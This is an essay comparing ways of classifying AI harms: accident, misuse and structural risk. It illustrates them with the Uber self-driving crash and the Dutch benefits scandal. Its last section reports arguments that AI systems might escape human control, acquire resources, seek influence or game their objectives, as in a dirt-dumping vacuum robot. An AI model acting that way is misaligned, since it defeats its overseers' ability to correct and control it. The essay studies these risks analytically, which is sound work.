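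In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger applied the same argument to existential risk. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless governments regulated them, as he would with any technology that can cause serious harm to other people. He argued that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the developers "should have known better" and some of them almost certainly did. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world. He thought that almost nobody wants that, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit.

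Many of the replies were about what "accident" means. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the forgiving word, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Olivier Coutu wrote that people who work on road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. He added that a child who breaks a vase and says it was an accident is hoping to be blamed less. Steven Byrnes replied that the American president's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame.

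The examples from Boeing and Three Mile Island show that people can call an event an "accident" and still blame someone for it, at least in industries with formal investigations. Coutu's examples show that the word can also soften blame. Nobody offered evidence about how AI developers or officials understand the word, so the argument rests mostly on each writer's own sense of what it implies.

Shah's reply is awkward for Krueger because it means that calling a risk structural might excuse developers even more. Krueger called it a good point and gave a different reason for his preference. He feared that people who hear "accident" will think developers simply need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. This argument is better than the one about blame, and it is very close to the Lawfare article's complaint that policy concentrates on the last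 step before the harm.

One commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that a machine-learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would decide the warning was meant for someone else. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would probably be better in most cases.

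Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse, rather than the words used for it. He had often told newcomers that he worried about an AI killing everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on, but they kept assuming he meant that somebody would do it on purpose. He needed some way to separate the two. But he came to agree that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined a war in which each side uses advanced AI to win, accepting that this will kill some people, and the two systems together kill everyone. In his view, this involves neither misuse nor a system doing something its designers never wanted it to do.

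Krueger later added that his main objection was to using "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options. The three-way split partly meets that objection by adding a third. He also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer. Clarke and Whittlestone had argued that claims of this kind have no clear meaning if structure is a perspective. Krueger may have meant that better incentives would remove most of the danger, which is a claim clear enough to debate.

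The discussion also gives a small indication of how widely the term was known by January 2023. Scott Emmons asked where "structural" came from, because the related literature he had seen used "systemic". Another commenter directed him to the Lawfare article, where they had first seen the term while following the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. That Cambridge course also assigned Dafoe's 2020 essay.

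Clarke conceded a good deal in his reply to Krueger. He had not meant that the Uber crash was simply an accident, and would now say that it could "partly" be described as one. He also now thought that the categories mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In his view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of these. One could call a risk an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly to malice, and structural if mostly to incentives, but Clarke thought it was unclear what "mostly" would mean. He now wanted people simply to keep all three causes in mind.

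### The Uber crash under each heading

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly wrote that a passenger died. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), completed nine months after the Lawfare article appeared.

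One can describe the crash as a failure of perception, the standard kind of AI accident. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times, labelling her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

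Zwetsloot and Dafoe had played down the car's failure to identify what it detected. They wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that the real problem was that engineers had turned emergency braking off. The car did detect something early enough, but Uber's own software did not understand what it was. Better perception alone might well have saved Herzberg's life. In a later simulation by Uber, improved software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

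The story of the disabled brake is also more complicated, because the car had two braking systems. Volvo had fitted its own automatic emergency brake at the factory, and Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors would work perfectly, but a British testing organisation also found in track tests that the same model of car could avoid a crash dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down considerably before hitting it.

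Uber's own software could brake, but the company had limited how it did so. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second, in case the danger was a false alarm or the human operator took over. If, after that second, gentler braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not use the hardest braking it was allowed if that would only make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

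Uber said it introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. That worry was reasonable for an immature system, since a car that stops suddenly for no reason can cause a crash. But the company was then relying almost entirely on its operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

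The evidence for career and market pressure comes largely from a November 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the self-driving project, and they wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. Some employees could earn large bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked engineers to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers emailed to say they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

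Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this story as evidence that the engineers had feared looking worse than their competitors. In their email, the engineers gave a different reason: sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. Both reasons may well have played a part, since a gentler car is more comfortable and one employee said as much. The accounts of seven anonymous insiders are decent evidence that the unit was under pressure, but weaker evidence of what the engineers were thinking when they wrote the email. The structural explanation is plausible, but the Lawfare article presents the motive as more certain than it was.

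The case is also hard to classify under the test in the Lawfare article, by which a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave it much the same. The answer depends on whether one imagines the operator behaving better or a different person doing the same job. Had the operator watched the road, Herzberg would probably have lived, so by this test the crash was not structural. But a different operator might have looked away too. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task". Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators at work.

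An attentive operator, Volvo's brake or better software could each probably have prevented the death, so it would be pointless to ask what percentage of the crash was structural, and the case supports Clarke and Whittlestone better than their own short description of it did. Macrae (2022) also examined the crash's social and organisational causes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. The article's subtitle includes the word "Accidents", so safety specialists can evidently use the term while looking at causes beyond the machine.

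### Five grades of fault

Krueger's post included a slide on legal notions of culpability, adapted from one by Henry Ashton. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed five grades of culpability. The first covers harm that somebody wanted, and the last covers harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The table applies these grades to the Uber crash only as an illustration, since the law varies by place and the NTSB does not assign blame.

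| Grade | What the person knew or wanted | How it might apply to the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | No sign that anybody did |
| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would follow as a side effect | Somebody would have had to know that the testing would kill a person |
| Recklessness | Knew that the harm might follow | Managers who knew that the software often misjudged pedestrians and still sent it out at night |
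| Negligence | Should have known | Supervisors who could have checked the videos of operators but rarely did |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Hard to apply, because Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks |

On the usual reading of the three-way split, only the top row is misuse. The other four rows count as accidents, if "accident" means any harm that people did not intend. Yet they call for different responses. If developers could not have known about a danger, the remedy is more research. If they should have known, standards and training may help. If they knew and carried on, more information will do little good, and a government may need penalties or the power to stop the work. An official who hears only that AI poses an "accident risk" cannot tell which response is needed.

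The grades fit Krueger's worry well. He was describing people who know their work might cause a disaster and do not want one, but continue because they expect to benefit. In law, that looks like recklessness, or oblique intent if they are sure of the result. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Seb Farquhar similarly placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse.

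Some of this behaviour might count as misuse under the Lawfare article's broad definition, since knowingly selling a dangerous system is unethical on most views. But few of the article's readers seem to have thought the term covered careless companies.

The grades apply to people rather than events, so the operator, the engineers and the managers could each deserve a different one. This helps a court, which has to decide what each person did, but makes the grades less convenient as headings for a briefing. They are also hard to apply to disasters that haven't happened. One commenter on Krueger's post called the line between accident and negligence "always a bit political", because it assigns blame for hypothetical events.

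More importantly, the grades leave out structure. A manager who takes a known risk because a rival is about to overtake the company gets the same grade as one who takes it out of laziness. Pressure may count as an excuse, but the grade does not show where the pressure came from or how to reduce it. The NTSB, by contrast, recommended measures that would affect Uber's competitors as well as Uber. It recommended that the federal government require every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that Arizona make developers apply before testing.

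### A misleading word and an overlapping category

Krueger's objection applies mostly to the wording of the split. Replacing "accident" with "unintended harm", and adding that the people responsible may have known the danger, answers most of it. The legal grades also show that the category is broad, ranging from blameless engineers to reckless managers. It can still be a sound category, and writers who need more detail can divide it further.

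Clarke and Whittlestone's objection applies to the classification itself, so renaming the categories would not fix the problem. "Accident" and "misuse" describe the final event in a series of causes, while "structure" describes why people were in a position to let that event happen. The split is a little like sorting fires into kitchen fires, arson and fires in countries with poor building regulations, since many kitchen fires would also belong in the last group. Anyone who counts AI risks under the three headings will count some of them twice or leave out a real cause.

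The overlap does not matter when AI raises a risk without any AI system failing or being misused. If AI makes nuclear war more likely by exposing submarines, for example, structure is the only category that fits. The split therefore works as a classification for some of the "non-AI" risks that Clarke and Whittlestone described, but not for car crashes or most other harms that directly involve an AI system.

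### Sorting by accountability

In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, both at the University of California, Berkeley, published a classification that avoids much of this difficulty. Critch had already written about processes that tend to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out the steps, and Clarke and Whittlestone had described that as essentially the same idea as the structural perspective. The new classification covers harms to society as a whole and sorts them by who is accountable. It asks whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together and whether they did it deliberately. The answers form a decision tree that leads to one of six types:

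- many different parties create or use the technology, and nobody in particular is accountable for the result
- the technology has a much bigger effect than its creators expected
- its creators expected a big effect, but the effect is worse than they expected
- its creators knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking something else, such as profit
- criminals use it as a weapon
- states use it as a weapon

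The first type in Critch and Russell's scheme is close to structural risk, and the last two are misuse. The other three cover what the three-way split calls accidents. One of these is wilful indifference, the behaviour that Krueger thought the word "accident" concealed. The other two are honest mistakes that the legal grades would treat alike. A team may not expect its research prototype to leave the laboratory, or it may release a product to millions of people and wrongly expect it to do them good. Limiting access would help with the first mistake, and testing before release with the second.

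Critch and Russell's decision tree avoids counting any harm twice, but it does so by making the reader choose one category for each harm. If a company knowingly releases a dangerous system because it expects its competitors to do so anyway, the case would most naturally count as wilful indifference, since one identifiable company made the decision. That label doesn't record the competition that pushed the company towards the release. The classification is better than the three-way split for deciding whom to hold responsible, but no better at recording why they behaved badly.

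### Three kinds of structural risk

Kyle Kilian instead kept structural risk as a category in a 2024 paper. He called accidents and misuse more "proximate" risks, meaning closer to the harm, and tried to trace how changes in technology and society lead to them. This agrees with part of Clarke and Whittlestone's argument, because a structural risk in this sense can lead to an accident and need not be an alternative to it.

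Kilian divided structural risks into three groups. In the first, existing social conditions, such as competition, shape how people build and use AI. In the second, AI systems themselves change society. These two groups follow the two questions in the Lawfare article, in reverse order. In the third, AI and society keep making each other's problems worse in harmful feedback loops. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written that AI both shapes its environment and is shaped by it, but they had discussed the two directions separately.

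Kilian proposed research to map and simulate how these forces interact, and considered how to bring structure into policy planning. He did not try to work out how much of the total risk is structural. His approach is a sensible use of the category, though its boundaries remain vague. Almost every harm from AI has some social condition behind it, so a researcher still has to decide which conditions are important enough to include.

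The Uber crash shows why feedback loops may deserve their own group. Pressure to catch up with rivals had probably contributed to the crash, which then put Uber further behind because it grounded its test cars while Waymo and General Motors continued road testing. Uber made real improvements, including a second operator in each car and a change of radar frequency that allowed Volvo's emergency brake to stay on. But according to documents seen by Business Insider, senior managers heard at a meeting in September 2018 that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

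## Researchers who divided AI harms in other ways

Many researchers who studied harm from AI between 2019 and 2022 did not use the three-way split. They came from AI ethics, auditing and safety engineering, and focused mostly on systems already in use. Their main works from these years do not cite the Lawfare article, so it would be wrong to say they rejected it. Some did argue against related ideas, especially technical researchers' narrow definition of an accident.

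### Failures that developers should expect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short paper first presented at a workshop in 2020, also discusses the Uber crash. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who were then at New York University's AI Now Institute, took three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had set for accident research and compared each with real cases.

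Under Amodei and colleagues' definition, the harm in an accident is unexpected. But Raji and Dobbe pointed out that Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where failures were to be expected. The important question was what would protect people when the software failed. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the driver died. He could have taken over, but he had come to rely on the system too much.

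Raji and Dobbe wrote that the NTSB had declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the Arizona crash, but the NTSB had listed the company's failings only as contributing factors. Their argument still holds, because the NTSB did trace the lack of supervision to the company.

Raji and Dobbe's second case concerned side effects, which technical researchers usually describe as harm that a designer did not foresee. In this case, Netflix exposed customers' private viewing records through a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. Raji and Dobbe argued that companies sometimes knowingly act against other people's interests for their own benefit, and they therefore objected to assuming that designers mean well.

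This comes close to the structural perspective because it also looks beyond the engineer. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe described pressures that leave even well-meaning people with little choice, while Raji and Dobbe described powerful organisations choosing whose interests count. Agreements between competitors might relieve those pressures, but they would do little for people who have no say in how a company treats them. Raji and Dobbe wanted the affected communities to help set safety requirements and to have some real means of dissent.

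In the third case, a Houston cancer centre invested $62 million over five years in a tool based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. When a promising new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer on evidence from very few patients, Watson did not change its advice. The programme ended before any doctor trusted the tool with real patients. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should test their lists of safety problems against cases like these, because they can misjudge how things go wrong if they rely on theory alone.

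### Whether the product works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took the argument further in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complaining that scholars and policymakers were assuming that AI products work. Their first example was MiDAS, a system in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

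Raji and colleagues started with a public database of over 800 incidents and controversies, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted these by what was wrong with the product:

- The task was impossible, such as judging from someone's face whether they are a criminal.
- The engineering was poor. Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors.
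- The product failed after deployment, because conditions changed, somebody attacked it or people used it in ways its designers had not planned for.
- The seller misrepresented it. ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

This scheme can put accidents and misuse in the same category. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which raised the risk of identifying the wrong person. Someone using the three-way split might call that misuse, but Raji and colleagues treated it as a product failure, because designers can anticipate such behaviour and add instructions, warnings or error messages. They also counted deliberate attacks, such as fooling a face scanner with a 3D-printed mask, as product failures.

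They did not discuss the three-way split, but they criticised two of the worries behind it. They thought that people who fear malicious use, as in the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, and people who fear a superintelligent system escaping control both assume that the technology is highly competent. They called the second worry "extremely premature". They were judging the AI of 2022, and evidence of faulty products from the previous decade could not show how dangerous more capable systems would become.

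This approach has a practical legal advantage, because a regulator who knows that a product does not work can object to its sale without first settling a difficult argument about ethics. Raji and colleagues wrote that "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers may also have a claim for breach of warranty. But no American court had yet found a company liable for defective software under product liability law.

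Raji and colleagues chose the 283 cases because the technology had failed, so the cases show that AI products fail in many ways, but not how much of the harm from AI comes from failure. Raji and colleagues also excluded cases caused by the surrounding infrastructure or environment, which left out much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure.

### Who gets hurt

A system can also do harm by working as designed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) made this point about language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. If the writing contains prejudice, an accurate model will reproduce it. In one test the paper cited, GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

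Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas:

1. discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
2. leaks of private or dangerous information
3. misinformation
4. malicious uses
5. harms from talking to a system that seems human
6. effects on jobs, access and the environment

Weidinger and colleagues divided the risks of language models into six areas, and for each they gave a mechanism and the types of harm that could follow. The fourth area, malicious uses, is misuse under another name. The sixth, which covers automation, access and environmental harms, resembles structural risk because it includes inequality and worse working conditions, which depend on the wider economy as well as on the model. The other four have no obvious counterpart in the three-way split. Weidinger and colleagues did not argue against the split, and one can read their list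 as a more detailed division for language models alone.

Classifying harms by who gets hurt changes which problems people try to fix. Efforts to remove toxic language from a model can make it work less well for marginalised groups, so a developer who measured only toxicity would think the model had improved. For this reason, Weidinger and colleagues wanted developers to consider the risks together.

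Amazon's hiring software shows the difference between asking who gets hurt and asking whether the product works. Amazon tried to build a system to rank applicants by their CVs, but abandoned the project. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected that, but the system still disadvantaged women because it had learned from the company's past hiring. Weidinger and colleagues used the case to explain how a model can carry old discrimination into new decisions, and how hard this is to fix when suitable training data does not exist.

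Raji and colleagues complained instead that auditors of hiring software rarely check whether it can identify good employees. Auditors usually check whether a tool selects enough people from protected groups, using a rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 80%. A program that picked applicants at random could pass that check but would be useless to the employer. A tool that predicts performance well may still shut out a group that has had fewer opportunities, so neither check can replace the other. Under the three-way split, both failures would probably count as accidents.

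### Accidents as failures of organisations

Safety engineers have even less reason to separate accidents from structure. Dobbe's chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduced AI researchers to the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents in complex systems controlled partly by software. He wrote it for the same Oxford handbook that includes Dafoe's chapter on AI governance, but did not cite the Lawfare article.

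Leveson's approach treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators as well as its machinery. Even a perfectly reliable component can contribute to a disaster. Dobbe gave the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. Engineers may remove bias from the model's output, but if police use it to send more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests then become data for the next model. The discrimination comes from the combination of software and police practice, so engineers cannot remove it by correcting the software alone.

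Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked policymakers to look further back along the chain of causes. Leveson doubts that a chain is the right model, because investigators who follow one tend to stop at a broken part or a careless operator. She prefers to ask which constraints should have kept the system out of a dangerous state and why nobody enforced them. A constraint can be a physical barrier, a company rule or a law. In the case of the Florida crash, one constraint could be that Tesla must prevent drivers from using Autopilot in conditions that its cameras cannot handle.

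This kind of analysis also covers competition. Dobbe cited Jens Rasmussen, another pioneer of the field, who found that safety measures tend to decay when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. The eventual accident may look as though it had been "waiting for its release", much like the avalanche in the Lawfare article. Like Arnold and Toner, Dobbe pointed to competition in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. An engineer who already considers such pressures in every accident investigation gains little from a separate category called structure, and the category might be a drawback if colleagues took it as permission to leave those pressures out.

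The two approaches differ most over harms that no organisation controls, where the structural perspective has more to offer. Dobbe advised designers to draw a system's boundary around conditions they can at least partly influence, and to bring in institutions where they cannot. That works for a car company and its regulator, but it is much harder to apply to two nuclear powers that fear each other's submarine tracking, because no designer or regulator is responsible for both.

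Leveson's last lesson, "Blame is the enemy of safety", also conflicts with Krueger's objection that the word "accident" lets developers off too lightly. Dobbe thought that people who fear punishment will hide information that could prevent the next accident, though he did not want to excuse anyone. This is a good reason to protect an employee who reports a fault, but a weaker reason to protect a company that knows about the fault and does nothing.

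Some writers on AI failures used the technical account of accidents that Raji and Dobbe found too narrow. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide by Williams and Yampolskiy, took five problems from Amodei and colleagues and gave examples and preventive measures. It described side effects as things the AI does "by accident or indifference", such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Raji and Dobbe would have asked whether the company that sold the robot had been indifferent. Dobbe has continued to criticize the technical framing, including in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report.

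### Sorting recorded harms

People who maintain records of AI harm need categories that different readers will apply the same way. In 2023 CSET, which had published the 2021 brief on AI accidents, produced a framework for this purpose. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. A reader can often make both distinctions from a news report, without knowing whether competition had pressured the developer.

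A later CSET report grouped six mechanisms of AI harm by intent. The three deliberate ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems and attacks on AI systems. The three unintended ones are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight and harms from introducing a system into an unsuitable setting. This is close to the old division between misuse and accidents, with each half divided further. The report has no separate category for structural risks, though some structural causes could help explain why human oversight failed.

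*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected risks that other writers had described, rather than incidents. Its database, which MIT hosts, codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each is coded separately, so the database has a place for deliberate acts by an AI system, which fit neither accident nor misuse very well in the three-way split.

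The coding is less suited to structural risk. If several companies cut back on testing because each fears the others, humans have caused the risk, but it is hard to say whether they did so intentionally, since each company meant to save time but none wanted the combined result. A coder has to choose an answer or leave the question open, and either way the record doesn't show the competition between the companies.

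### The Dutch benefits scandal under each scheme

The Dutch childcare benefits case makes these differences easier to compare. The authorities used a risk classification system to check claims, and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were divorces and suicides. Dobbe, writing while investigations were still under way, said that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Officials as well as software were responsible for the decisions.

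Under the three-way split, this case would most obviously count as an accident, because the authorities presumably did not intend to accuse innocent families. Someone could also call it misuse, since selecting people for investigation by ethnicity is unethical whatever the motive, or structural, if officials were under pressure to find fraud and had little reason to worry about false accusations. All three descriptions may be partly true, but they don't identify what the government should have changed first.

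The table gives the most likely treatment of the case in the other schemes.

| Scheme | Likely description | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and Dobbe | Harm to people with little power over the system | Families had no part in deciding what counted as safe |
| Raji and colleagues | Engineering failure | Poor design and no effective way to appeal |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Unfair discrimination, if the system used a language model | Which groups lost money and why |
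| Dobbe | Missing constraints across the whole system | No feedback about the effect on families |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure or failed human oversight | The harm was probably unintended |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human or AI cause, unintentional, after deployment | How the case compares with other risks |

Dobbe offered the most useful diagnosis because he listed what anyone controlling such a process needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, accurate information about what is happening, and an understanding of what their actions will do. The Dutch authorities could act, but they relied on illegitimate information and didn't understand what an accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argued that if they had analyzed those effects from the beginning, they would have seen the need for legal protection and a fair way to dispute the result.

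Raji and colleagues would get to the appeals process more quickly. They described the lack of an appeals process as a recurring fault in systems that allocate government benefits, and counted it as a missing safety feature, like a smoke alarm without a failsafe. An official with an hour to prepare would probably find their list easier to use than a full analysis of the system. The list could also lead the official to ask whether the software should have been put into use at all, which is easy to overlook when discussing how to make it fairer.

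### Anticipating harms and recording them

This comparison is a little unfair to the three-way split, because the Dutch scandal had already happened, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for officials who had to prepare for harms nobody had yet seen. A database of incidents can't include a future war that AI made more likely, and if that war came, the people recording it might never learn that better submarine tracking had played a part. Broad categories can at least remind officials to look for dangers that nobody has recorded.

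Raji and Dobbe would probably answer that speculation also needs checking against experience. They wanted researchers to base their understanding of safety on real cases, since a plausible theory may describe the wrong problem. Their advice is sound for cars and hospitals, where failures are frequent enough to learn from. It helps less with a catastrophe that can happen only once, although near misses and accidents with older technology may still give some evidence.

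Researchers could also look ahead without the three-way split. Weidinger and colleagues, who set out to anticipate harm, sorted risks by kind of harm and marked each one as either "observed" or "anticipated". They marked lower job quality and damage to creative work as anticipated. But they deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, so their list was not meant to cover the more extreme dangers that worried Dafoe.

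The defence is therefore strongest for structural risks that extend beyond any one organisation, and weakest for ordinary accidents. An official writing rules for benefit systems in 2022 could study thousands of false accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands, and had little to gain by starting from three broad headings.

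## Where misalignment was placed: under accidents, under structure or on its own

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention misalignment in 2019, so writers who used the three-way split and also worried about AI systems with the wrong goals had to decide where that risk belonged. Some treated misalignment as a kind of accident. Others thought the danger came mainly from the competition that leads people to rely on such systems, which would make it structural. Still others gave misalignment its own heading, as Google DeepMind did in a 2025 paper that Dafoe co-wrote.

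The heading matters because it suggests a remedy. An official who hears "accident" will think of better engineering, and one who hears "structural risk" may think of agreements between competitors. If misalignment is separate from both, the closest comparison may be an employee the employer can't fully trust.

### Misalignment as an accident

A system that pursues an unintended goal easily fits the Lawfare article's description of an accident, and technical researchers had already classified it that way. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by cause. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, so that the system causes harmful side effects or games its reward. The objective may be right but take too many resources to check often. Or the system may behave badly while it is learning or when conditions change. Belfield followed this convention in 2022 by using a picture of paper clips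 to represent accidents.

The most careful version of this view is in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe and used the split to organise three arguments. They placed the "control problem", the worry that people may be unable to control a very capable AI system, under accidental risks. They placed races to develop AI under structural risks and the use of AI in weapons under misuse. Their chapter shows that the split was used in full in academic work, as well as in the talks and courses of those years.

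Vold and Harris complained that people who worried about the control problem had rarely set out their argument in full, so they did it themselves:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence, and people may not be able to control such a system.
2. How intelligent a system is does not determine what goals it has. An uncontrollable system could therefore have goals that conflict with human values.
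3. Almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, and these can conflict with human interests.
4. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

Vold and Harris illustrated the second step with a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine does so by inventing a catalyst that works very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone slowly suffocates. Vold and Harris stressed that the argument does not require AI to be conscious, to have human emotions or to want to hurt anyone.

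The best reason to call misalignment an accident is that the word rules out malice and connects the ocean machine to failures that engineers already know. Vold and Harris imagined a vacuum robot judged by how much dirt it picks up, which does best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. If the two cases have the same cause, work on failures like the robot's may help to prevent the catastrophe, as Sharkey had hoped in 2017.

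It is less certain that they have the same cause. Vold and Harris wrote that it was not obvious that such tricks in current systems were evidence about more intelligent ones. They also considered the existential danger a "(very) low probability risk", because it depends on an advanced system's motivations and its power to change the world. They gave no figure for that probability, and they were judging the AI of 2021 or earlier.

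Vold and Harris classed the control problem as an accident risk, but they put a main reason why nobody prevents it under structural risk, in their chapter's next section, on races. There they described Bostrom's argument that developers may be able to install a control mechanism only after a system is nearly finished. A careful team would then have to pause, and in a close race it would lose its lead to a team that did not.

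### Misalignment as a result of competition

In March 2019, a month after the Lawfare article, Paul Christiano published an essay called "What failure looks like". Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had co-written the 2016 paper on accidents. The first part of his essay describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure, and much worse at achieving what they care about. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safer, and easier to raise a company's profits than to make it useful to its customers.

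In Christiano's story, people hand more and more decisions to such systems, and the measures gradually diverge from what they were supposed to track. Some people notice, but the economy appears to be doing well, and a country that slows down will fall behind. Eventually human reasoning has little effect on what happens. The second part of the essay, which is closer to the familiar fear of a hostile AI, describes systems that have learned to seek influence and may all fail at once.

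The first part of the story fits the Lawfare article's test well. A company that refused to hand over decisions would probably lose business to others, and the overall risk would hardly change. Clarke and Whittlestone likewise included gradual handovers of control to AI among the risks with structural causes. The people in the story can be competent and well-meaning at every step, so an official who looks only for faulty systems or reckless engineers might find nothing to correct until it is too late.

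Krueger extended the argument to sudden catastrophes. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* he wrote that even the "stories of doom" told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, involve races and teams that find excuses for cutting corners on safety. Krueger added that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI". In his view, a risk can be structural even if a misaligned system does all the damage, because incentives explain why people built and released the system.

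A recent version of this argument, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), holds that organisations that build AI may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, however capable their systems become. The drift happens through the organisation's own tests and reviews, so staff can complete all of them without preventing it. The argument relies on a pattern found in three earlier technological disasters. Those are a reasonable place to look for warnings, but they can't show how often organisations with this pattern end in disaster, because the comparison leaves out those that avoided one.

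The structural account is also incomplete, because competition explains why people would use a system they do not fully trust but not why the system has the wrong goal. If somebody worked out how to train AI on what people really want, much of the harm in Christiano's story might disappear even with the competition unchanged. If the competition stopped instead, researchers would have more time but would still have to solve the technical problem. Dafoe's 2020 essay had put both the race and the technical problem under the superintelligence perspective.

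### A heading of its own

Some people, such as Dewey, had separated misalignment from other risks before the Lawfare article. There is less evidence that anyone did so within the three-way split in 2021. Vold and Harris gave the control problem most of their attention but kept it under accidents. There is better evidence from April 2022, when GovAI asked NIST for an alignment principle, separately from its requests on misuse and systemic risk.

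The clearest case of misalignment being listed separately is an article on HSToday, the website of *Homeland Security Today*, an American publication for security professionals. The article, published no earlier than late August 2022, divides the main medium- and long-term risks from AI into "misuse or accidents, structural risks, and misaligned objectives", and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structure. Its disclaimer mentions the National Intelligence University and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so its authors probably had connections to American intelligence.

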